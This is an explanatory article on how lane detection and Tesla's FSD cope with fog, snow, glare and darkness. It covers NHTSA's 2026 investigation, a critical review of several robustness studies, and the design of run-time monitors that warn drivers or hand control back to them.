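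In its letter of July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about three parts of this delay: how long the system takes to recognize an obstruction after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching off. If recognition takes one second and the alert another, a car at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres before the driver learns of the problem.

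In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking at the road or a phone can easily miss a silent message on a screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the changes and provide any tests of their effect on drivers.

Drivers learn to ignore a system that warns too often, and needless braking can cause a crash. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system reacts, but it will then usually miss more cases of real fog or glare. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and for the threshold in use. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla's training, validation and test sets contain. Without those numbers, a good overall validation score would not show how well the degradation detector works in these conditions, just as a lane detector's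 score on clean images does not show how well it works on degraded ones.

NHTSA's investigation of FSD is limited to reduced visibility, which the agency defines as conditions that the car can't clear, such as fog, dust and certain light sources. General rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because the car has wipers and headlights, but they were among the most harmful conditions in other tests. Water on the windshield caused all the problems in AAA's test, and darkness lowered the accuracy of the networks in Quebec by 40 points.

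### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an improved degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after reporting a November 2023 fatal crash to NHTSA. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That analysis gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. Even the three it might have affected could still have happened, since an earlier alert doesn't guarantee that the driver reacts in time.

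In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a separate remedy for glare, which it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claims the method eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If the method uses the sensor's raw readings, as the name suggests, it could recover contrast that later image processing removes, but not a marking where the sensor itself is saturated. It would also do little against fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use the method.

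The agency has also asked for the test records and messages behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It considers the document relevant to the limits of a system that uses only cameras.

Tesla has publicly described few limits on the conditions in which FSD can work. NHTSA quotes a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions". The agency has asked Tesla whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. Drivers who believe them have less reason to take over when fog appears. NHTSA notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired.

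Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 questions, including those on individual crashes, internal tests and software changes. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) reports that an engineering analysis can lead the agency to seek a recall. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation, and Tesla's answers were not public.

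### Why nine crashes do not give a failure rate

Calculating a rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far Teslas had driven on FSD in fog, dust and glare. The rate would be one crash per 1.1 million miles if that distance were 10 million miles, and one per 56 million if it were 500 million. The count of 3.2 million vehicles cannot replace the mileage, because many owners of equipped cars may rarely or never use FSD. Judging whether FSD makes driving in fog more dangerous would also require the crash rate of people driving similar cars by hand in the same fog.

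NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, separated by driving mode and vehicle model but not by weather. The data would give an overall crash rate for FSD, but not its crash rate in fog.

If crashes occur independently, chance could produce a count of nine when the long-run average over the same distance is anywhere from about four to 17. The count is also probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

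The crashes are poor evidence about lane detection. In the additional crashes identified through Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A car can follow its lane perfectly and still hit a vehicle it failed to detect. If FSD drifts toward the edge of a foggy road and the driver steers back, there is no crash to report, so crash reports miss most of the lane errors that AAA's test would have counted.

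FSD also does much more than detect lanes. According to NHTSA, it plans a path from traffic signs and signals, vehicles, pedestrians and the road itself. It may stay in its lane without visible markings by following the car in front, or fail for reasons unrelated to the markings. So one can't calculate how many F1 points its lane detection loses in fog from the nine crashes, or predict how often a Tesla would crash in fog from a research detector's F1.

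The investigation establishes only that, in several crashes on public roads, a widely sold system kept driving in conditions that impaired its cameras and gave the driver little or no warning. That can be treated as a design problem even without exposure data.

### Dry test tracks and switching off

"Often these systems are tested in somewhat perfect conditions," AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon, told ABC News (2021). For example, Euro NCAP, which awards safety stars to new cars in Europe, used a lane-support protocol before 2026 that required a dry track, no rain or snow, and visibility of more than one kilometre. Daylight tests had to take place without strong shadows across the track, and never while driving straight toward or away from direct sun. These rules make results repeatable and comparisons between cars fair, but they exclude nearly every condition known to trouble lane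 detectors, so the score reflects how the whole car performs in good conditions. In 2026 Euro NCAP introduced a four-stage rating, in which lane support counts toward the crash avoidance stage.

United Nations regulations, which apply in Europe and many other countries, deal with bad weather mainly by letting manufacturers set limits. UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering systems, requires a lane-keeping function used with hands on the wheel to stop the car from crossing a lane marking under conditions that the manufacturer declares. A manufacturer can exclude dense fog from those conditions. The function may then go into standby in dense fog, but the car has to display this to the driver.

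The rules are stricter when the driver is allowed to stop watching the road. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to detect weather that shortens the range of its sensors and to compensate for it. The system may stay off, slow down or hand control back to the driver. During a handover, it must keep driving while it asks the driver to take over, and the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the system starts to stop the car.

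The United States does not use this system of approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a safety defect. In the Tesla case, the suspected defect is that FSD fails to recognize fog and warn the driver. The agency does not object to FSD switching itself off in fog, but switching off just before a crash would not exclude the crash from the investigation, because NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was active at some point in the preceding 15 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres in that time.

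## Training and monitoring for bad conditions

Engineers can make the system work better in a condition such as fog, through training, image processing or extra sensors, or they can have the car recognize the condition and stop relying on the network. Many published gains from training look large, but how much would carry over to the road depends on the baseline the researchers chose and on how closely their test images resemble the new training images.

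### Training on generated weather

Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet on 4,000 normal images plus 4,000 generated images each of snow, rain, fog, night and dusk. F1 on generated snow rose to 84.9. Their abstract reports a gain of 38.8 points over a detector trained on only 4,000 normal images. The gain is 33.1 points over a detector trained on 24,000 normal images, which is a fairer baseline because the training sets are the same size. The table uses this baseline for the generated test images. The last column gives the gain on the 200 real photographs of each condition, again with training sets of equal size.

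| Test images | Trained on normal images | Trained with generated weather | Gain | Gain on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.3 | 91.6 | 4.4 | – |
| Snow | 51.8 | 84.9 | 33.1 | 20.2 |
| Rain | 71.5 | 85.3 | 13.8 | 2.8 |
| Fog | 58.3 | 85.4 | 27.1 | 15.6 |
| Night | 62.7 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Dusk | 75.6 | 92.0 | 16.4 | 48.5 |

On real snow, F1 rose from 35.4 to 55.7. This gain is useful but only about 60% of the gain on generated snow, and the detector still misses or misplaces many lines. The training images and the generated test images came from the same generator, so part of the larger gain may come from learning features specific to that generator's snow. The gain on real rain is so small that it could be due to chance. At night and dusk, the gains are larger on real photographs than on generated images, mainly because the original detector did so badly on the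 real ones.

The rise on normal images is suspicious, since the new training set contained only a sixth as many normal images. Varied weather may have made the detector rely less on particular colours. But a generated image shows the same road and lane lines as its original photograph, and the paper doesn't state whether all versions of a photograph were kept in the same part of the data split. If they weren't, the detector had already trained on many of the test roads in other weather. The results on real photographs don't have this problem, so they are the best evidence in the study.

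Zhao and colleagues write that their images improve every detector they tested. They trained CLRNet and 13 other designs on the images, but give scores from before and after that training only for CLRNet. A larger version of CLRNet scored 81.0 on generated snow, 3.9 points below the smaller one, so a difference of a few points between two trained detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

### Fine-tuning DAVE-2 on disturbed drives

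Lambertenghi and colleagues used closed-loop driving to improve DAVE-2. They let the trained network drive two new, randomly generated roads in the Udacity simulator while their software altered its camera images, using every type of change at five intensities. In the background, an expert program that had access to the course of the road recorded the steering and throttle commands it would have given at each moment. The team then trained the network for one pass through these images and commands, and tested it on the harder set of roads with the simulator's own weather.

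| Simulated weather | Success before | Success after | Failed roads before | Failed roads after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 78% | 5 | 3 |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% | 6 | 5 |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 9 | 3 |
| Moonlight | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | 21% | 78% | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 12 | 6 |
| Dark and overcast | 5% | 85% | 7 | 2 |

After fine-tuning, the network failed on three roads in each of rain, snow, moonlight and starlight, the same number as in normal weather. These may be the same three roads each time, too difficult for the network in any weather. In fog, it still failed on three more. The rise from 5% to 85% in the darkest setting is probably overstated, because the 5% looks like a misprint for 50%.

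The altered images are only one possible cause of the improvement. The network also trained on two new roads and on off-centre views, which its first training set probably lacked because the expert program that drove the car for that set stays close to the lane centre. In the second round the network drove, strayed because of the disturbed images, and received the expert's correction for each off-centre view. Even if the network learned nothing about fog, this practice at returning to the lane would help most in bad weather, where the car strays most.

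The study has no control that separates these causes. One could fine-tune a second copy of the network on the same two roads with unaltered images, occasionally pushing the car off centre. If this copy still failed on eight or nine roads in snow, the altered images would account for most of the improvement, whereas only four failures would mean they contributed little. The network failed on two fewer roads in normal weather, which gives a rough idea of the general improvement, and on six fewer in snow.

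The fine-tuning filters included fog and snow, so only the simulator's rendering of those conditions was new. None of the filters imitated rain, so rain is a better test of whether the training generalizes. In rain, the number of failed roads fell from eight to three. SegFormer, the segmentation network in the same study, also improved most in rain after similar training. Its average overlap with the correct labels rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain and from 0.66 to 0.72 in normal weather.

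The fine-tuned network also weaved more. Jitter in successful runs rose from 2.3% to 5.2% in normal weather and from 3.1% to 4.4% in snow. This may partly be because the average now includes harder roads that the old network never finished. Comparing jitter only on roads that both networks completed would show whether this is the case.

### Worst-case training and held-out corruptions

Engineers can also choose training images according to where the network currently does worst. In 2021, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, did this with a network of the DAVE-2 design and several others. They used nine basic image changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. In each round they tested the network on several levels of each change, picked the level with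 the lowest accuracy, and trained on those nine sets plus the clean images. In symbols, they looked for

max over θ of [ min over p of MA(θ, U_p) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters, p for the chosen level of each change, and U_p for the resulting images. MA is mean accuracy, the share of steering predictions within a given limit of the driver's angle, averaged over six limits from 1.5° to 75°. This is a lenient score, since an error of 10° still earns half credit. A final stage trained the network on clean images alone and stopped if overall accuracy began to fall.

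To test generalization, the team held seven corruption types out of training: motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog. The table shows the corruption error of three training methods on one set of recorded drives, as a percentage of the error of the network without special training. Plain augmentation adds all the altered images to the training set at once, while AugMix, an established method, blends several altered versions of an image.

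| Training method | Nine basic changes | Changes combined | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain augmentation | 51% | 76% | 82% |
| AugMix | 67% | 68% | 88% |
| Shen and colleagues | 37% | 54% | 62% |

Plain augmentation removed about half of the error on the types of change used in training, but less than a fifth on the held-out types. Testing only on the familiar changes would have greatly overstated its benefit. Worst-case training kept more of its benefit on the held-out types. It also raised accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points, while AugMix lowered it by 5.2.

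The abstract's gain of "up to 77%" on unseen corruptions is the largest single improvement, measured on Audi recordings. The average improvement was 33 points on those recordings and 7 points on one set of Honda recordings. These are all open-loop results, so they don't show whether a car would have stayed in its lane.

Shen and colleagues also divide accuracy on the held-out types (82.9%) by accuracy on the nine basic changes (88.4%) and call the result, 0.94, the generalization ratio. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that training carries over almost completely, but the ratio also depends on how hard the two sets are. If these figures come from the same recordings as the table, the held-out types were easier to begin with, because the network without special training scored about 69% on them and 64% on the basic changes, a ratio of 1.07.

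Some of the test corruptions resembled those used in training. Motion blur and zoom blur are similar to the Gaussian blur used in training. The training shifts that lighten a colour channel replace each value v with (1 − α) × v + α × 255. Applying this to red, green and blue together gives the fog formula with bright white fog and the same transmission at every distance. Shen and colleagues trained on one channel at a time, so fog was still partly new.

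A stricter test would hold out a whole family of related corruptions. Suppose a lane detector trained on clean images has an F1 of 58 in fog. A second copy, trained on every corruption except fog and other changes that lower contrast, reaches 64, and a third, which also trains on fog, reaches 85. The share of the gain that doesn't depend on having seen fog is then

(64 − 58) / (85 − 58) = 22%

Repeating this for every family takes one extra training run each. The result indicates how the detector might cope with a condition nobody thought of, such as dust. For fog itself, the manufacturer would use the third copy and test it on fog from another source.

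### Pasting misleading patches into other images

Zhang, Liu and colleagues developed a training method to counter environmental illusions. It uses the detector's attention map, which shows the image regions that most affect the detector's output. In images where the detector's accuracy is below average, the method finds regions with high attention but little overlap with a labelled lane line, such as a dark stripe beside the lane. It cuts out a rectangle around each region and pastes it into a low-attention area of another training image. The labels stay the same, so the detector learns that the stripe isn't a lane line. The method also moves neglected regions into high-attention areas.

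In tests with LaneATT and UFLD, the new method raised average accuracy under illusions by 4.23 points. Older methods, such as blanking out random rectangles or training on deliberate attacks, raised it by 1.24 points on average. Illusions had lowered the two detectors' accuracy by 5.3 and 4.4 points, so the new method appears to recover most of the loss. Confirming this would also require the retrained detectors' accuracy on the original scenes, because if that rose by four points too, illusions would still lower accuracy by as much as before.

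Point accuracy is also a poor score for this purpose because it doesn't penalize extra lines. F1 results would be more informative. A test on GANet, the keypoint detector most affected by illusions, would also help, since a method that works on two detectors may not work on one that groups separate points into lanes.

For vision-language models, the team added a short text to each question and adjusted its wording to draw the model's attention to things that affect the road. Combined with the image method, this raised the answer grade by 3.8 points. Illusions had lowered the grade by only 2.4 and 1.4 points for the two models tested, so at least part of the gain must come from generally better answers.

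### Removing the weather from the image

Another network can remove rain, snow or fog from the image before it reaches the detector, as an alternative to retraining the detector. Zhao and colleagues tested six such networks with CLRNet on their real photographs. The table shows the best one for each condition, with its delay on a fast desktop graphics card.

| Condition | F1, no removal | F1, weather removed | Delay | F1, trained on generated weather |
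|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 74.8 | 74.9 | 9.2 ms | 77.6 |
| Snow | 35.4 | 37.2 | 6.3 ms | 55.7 |
| Fog | 50.0 | 53.2 | 7.4 ms | 65.6 |

With 200 photographs per condition, all three gains from weather removal could be due to chance. One snow-removal network lowered F1 slightly. The supplementary images show that these networks remove some of the streaks, flakes and haze, but the scene still looks like bad weather. The networks can't recover a marking that has left no trace in the image, and if they add one, it may be in the wrong place. The comparison slightly disadvantages weather removal, because CLRNet had never been trained on cleaned images, which may have artefacts. Retraining CLRNet on cleaned images would show whether the two remedies work better together.

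A car moving at 30 metres a second travels only about 30 centimetres in 10 milliseconds, but the delays would be longer on the slower computers used in cars. The fog network described below processes 193 images a second on the same type of graphics card and 38 on a computer designed for vehicles. If weather removal slows down by the same factor of five, a 10-millisecond delay becomes 50 milliseconds, which is longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

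*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie, 2025) compares the two approaches in closed-loop driving. One controller removes the snowflakes from the image, estimates the lane's centre line as a polynomial curve, and then steers. The other maps the snowy image directly to driving commands. Both learned by trial and error in the CARLA simulator while an opposing program interfered with their commands, as a slippery road would. The direct controller followed the lane more accurately in simulation and on a small robot car.

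This doesn't show that snow removal was the weak point, because the controllers differ in other ways too. Both also receive the car's lateral deviation and heading as separate inputs. A controller given the car's distance from the lane centre can stay in its lane on a straight road without a camera. Running the same test with blank images would show how much the direct controller depends on the camera. Aghdasian and colleagues also used the same simulated towns for training and validation, so the results are weak evidence of how the controllers would perform on unfamiliar roads.

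### A network designed for fog

Zhang, Ma and colleagues changed the detector itself. Their network relates distant parts of the image, so that a clear stretch of road can help to locate a hidden one, and shares information between neighbouring lane lines. An extra branch learns to predict edges, including those of labelled lines that fog has nearly erased. On FoggyLane, their set of real foggy images, the network reached an F1 of 95.0, compared with 92.1 for CLRNet, the best of the other detectors. At the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75, the scores were 77.3 and 72.2.

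The new parts account for little of that lead. The team tested them one at a time in a smaller version of the network. The global connections added 1.07 points, the sharing between lines 0.63 and the edge branch 0.28. Together they raised F1 from 90.4 to 92.3, which is 0.25 points above CLRNet. The remaining 2.7 points came with the larger version, so most of the lead may be due to size rather than anything specific to fog. Adding the same parts to CLRNet, or comparing networks with equal computation, would test the design better.

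The network beat the next-best method by only 0.7 points, 79.9 to 79.1, on the much larger FoggyCULane. Its 2.9-point lead on FoggyLane is less certain because that test set is small.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues conclude that their network is superior in both clear and foggy conditions, but all their scores are for foggy images. A car that drives in fog 1% of the time would gain nothing from a network that scores three points higher in fog and one point lower in clear weather. A manufacturer could use one network for fog and another for clear weather, but the car would then need a reliable way to recognize fog.

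### Roadside posts when snow buries the markings

No training method can make a buried marking visible. Gamerdinger and colleagues therefore also used the posts along German rural roads. They detect the posts, calculate their positions in three dimensions, and connect each pair of neighbouring posts on the same side with a smooth curve:

B(t) = (1 − t)³P₀ + 3(1 − t)²tP₁ + 3(1 − t)t²P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the positions of the two posts, t runs from 0 to 1 between them, and P₁ and P₂ set the direction of the curve at each end. Shifting this curve sideways by the standard distances gives the edge line and the line between the lanes. The number of lanes is the distance between opposite posts minus one metre, divided by the lane width. For posts eight metres apart and lanes 3.5 metres wide, that is (8 − 1)/3.5, or two lanes.

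The team tested the method with camera-based and lidar-based post detectors. The table gives the share of lane points within 10 centimetres of the correct position on roads completely covered by snow, for the best detector of each kind. The last column gives the results with computer-generated snowfall added.

| Method | Trained in summer | Trained in winter | Winter training and test with falling snow |
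|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, lane lines (RESA) | 0% | 29% | 11% |
| Camera, posts (YOLOv5) | 0% | 74% | 12% |
| Lidar, posts (PV-RCNN) | 74% | 74% | 72% |

The camera-based post detector trained in summer found nothing in winter because it had learned to pick out white posts against green fields. Winter training solved that problem, but most of it returned when snow was falling. Lidar measures distance and shape, so the colour of the background matters little. All these results come from simulation, and real snowfall also reflects laser light. A test on a real winter road would have to include posts that are dirty, missing or half buried by a snowplough.

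The ordinary lane detectors seemed to improve even more in the two-dimensional score, which counts points within five pixels. On snow-covered roads with posts, SCNN's accuracy rose from 4% to 75% after winter training. Its accuracy was 85% on equally snowy roads without posts, so the network was not using the posts. It may have learned where lane lines usually appear. All the roads in this simulated map have two lanes of a fixed width, and Gamerdinger and colleagues say this is why UFLD scored 62% under heavy snow with only summer training.

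A detector that always outputs the lane's usual position can score well if the recording car stayed near the lane centre. It would be useless in a closed loop, because its output would not change as the car drifted, so the controller would not correct the drift. Testing it on images from a car half a metre off centre would reveal this.

After winter training, SCNN's two-dimensional accuracy in light snow rose from 56% to 92%, but its three-dimensional accuracy fell from 47% to 6%. The drop is unexplained, but a fault in converting pixels to positions on the road could have caused it. Such a fault would exaggerate the advantage of using posts.

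### Event cameras in the dark

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel as they happen, rather than taking whole pictures. It therefore works in very dark and very bright scenes and produces little motion blur. In *RGB-Event Fusion for Robust Lane Detection*, Dong, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) combined an event camera with an ordinary camera, using an extended version of CLRNet. They labelled lane lines in 11,862 images from Swiss roads, recorded by day and night, and paired each image with 50 milliseconds of event data. They report that the combined network beat the earlier methods they compared it with.

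The event camera records little where the image barely changes. Distant markings move slowly in the image, so they produce few events. A solid line on a straight road may also produce few, because it stays in almost the same place in the image while the car follows it. Dong and colleagues therefore add edges from the ordinary image and keep information from earlier moments. These additions help less at night, when the ordinary image has few clear edges.

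To measure the sensor's value, one would train the same network without the event data and compare the two versions in darkness and glare. Fog would need a separate test, since an event camera can't restore the contrast that fog removes. In falling snow, the event data could even worsen the network's performance, because the camera records the changes in brightness caused by every flake that crosses its view.

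### Monitors that hand over control

A car needs a way to detect conditions that its network still can't handle. A run-time monitor is a program that checks each image, or the network's response to it, and triggers a warning, a lower speed or a handover to the driver when it detects a problem. One common design uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. This network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between an image and its copy signals a problem. Another design runs several lane detectors and measures how much their lines differ. A simpler monitor estimates contrast or visibility directly.

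Each of these monitors produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. They can run the monitor on many hours of ordinary driving and set the threshold so that alarms are rare. If a monitor produces one score a second and the manufacturer accepts one false alarm in ten hours, only one score in 36,000 may exceed the threshold. Estimating such a low rate takes hundreds of hours of varied driving.

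When bad conditions are rare, missing fewer failures means many more false alarms. Suppose the score follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 in normal conditions and 3 in fog, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The table shows the results for 10,000 seconds of driving (about 2.8 hours), including 100 seconds of fog.

| Threshold | Foggy seconds detected | Foggy seconds missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
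|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 1,571 | 6% |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 225 | 27% |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 79% |

At a threshold of 2, the monitor detects 84% of the fog, but nearly three quarters of its alarms are false because normal driving is much more common. Averaging four values of the score over four seconds reduces the errors. If the four values were independent, the standard deviation would halve, and a threshold of 1.5 would give an error rate of only 0.13% in both conditions. Real values are not independent, so the improvement would be smaller. A car at 30 metres a second would also travel 120 metres during the four seconds of averaging.

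The monitor must also distinguish dangerous images from those that are only unfamiliar. DAVE-2 completed at least 96% of its runs with impulse noise, which makes images look nothing like ordinary photographs, but only 30% with snow in the Udacity simulator. Shen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in open-loop steering when they used features from an image classifier to measure how far each altered set of images lay from the clean set. At comparable distances, changes in colour and brightness harmed steering more than blur and noise did. A threshold based only on unfamiliarity could therefore stop a car that is driving well on grainy images and let it continue when the images are dangerously dark.

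A shadow that resembles a lane line is harder still for a monitor to catch, because the rest of the image is sharp and familiar. Checking the camera against a different source, such as lidar, may work better. If lidar places the roadside posts in one position and the camera's lane lines imply another, at least one of the two is wrong. Two camera-based detectors trained on the same images may make the same mistake, so comparing them may not reveal it.

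Engineers can choose a better alarm threshold by recording when the car leaves its lane in closed-loop drives. An alarm then counts as correct only if a departure follows and the driver still has time to react. Stocco and colleagues found large steering errors in the three seconds before most failures of their small cars. That could be early enough for automatic braking, but the UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give a driver ten seconds to take over. Late alerts are also at issue in the US investigation of Tesla.

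Held-out corruptions are as important for monitors as for lane detectors. A threshold chosen with synthetic fog may fail in smoke or low sun, so the final test should use conditions that were not used to design the monitor. It should measure both the share of departures with a timely warning and the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving, because a monitor can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

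Retraining the lane network also changes what the monitor has to do. If the network now drives well in light fog, an old threshold will cause needless handovers there. Missing a necessary handover is a more serious risk. When a detector outputs no lines in thick fog, as SCNN mostly did in Nie and colleagues' test, the empty output is a simple sign that the road isn't visible. Training on images with hidden markings teaches a network to draw lines anyway. Its F1 may rise because many of those lines are correct, but the wrong ones look just as plausible, and the monitor can no longer rely on an empty output as a warning.
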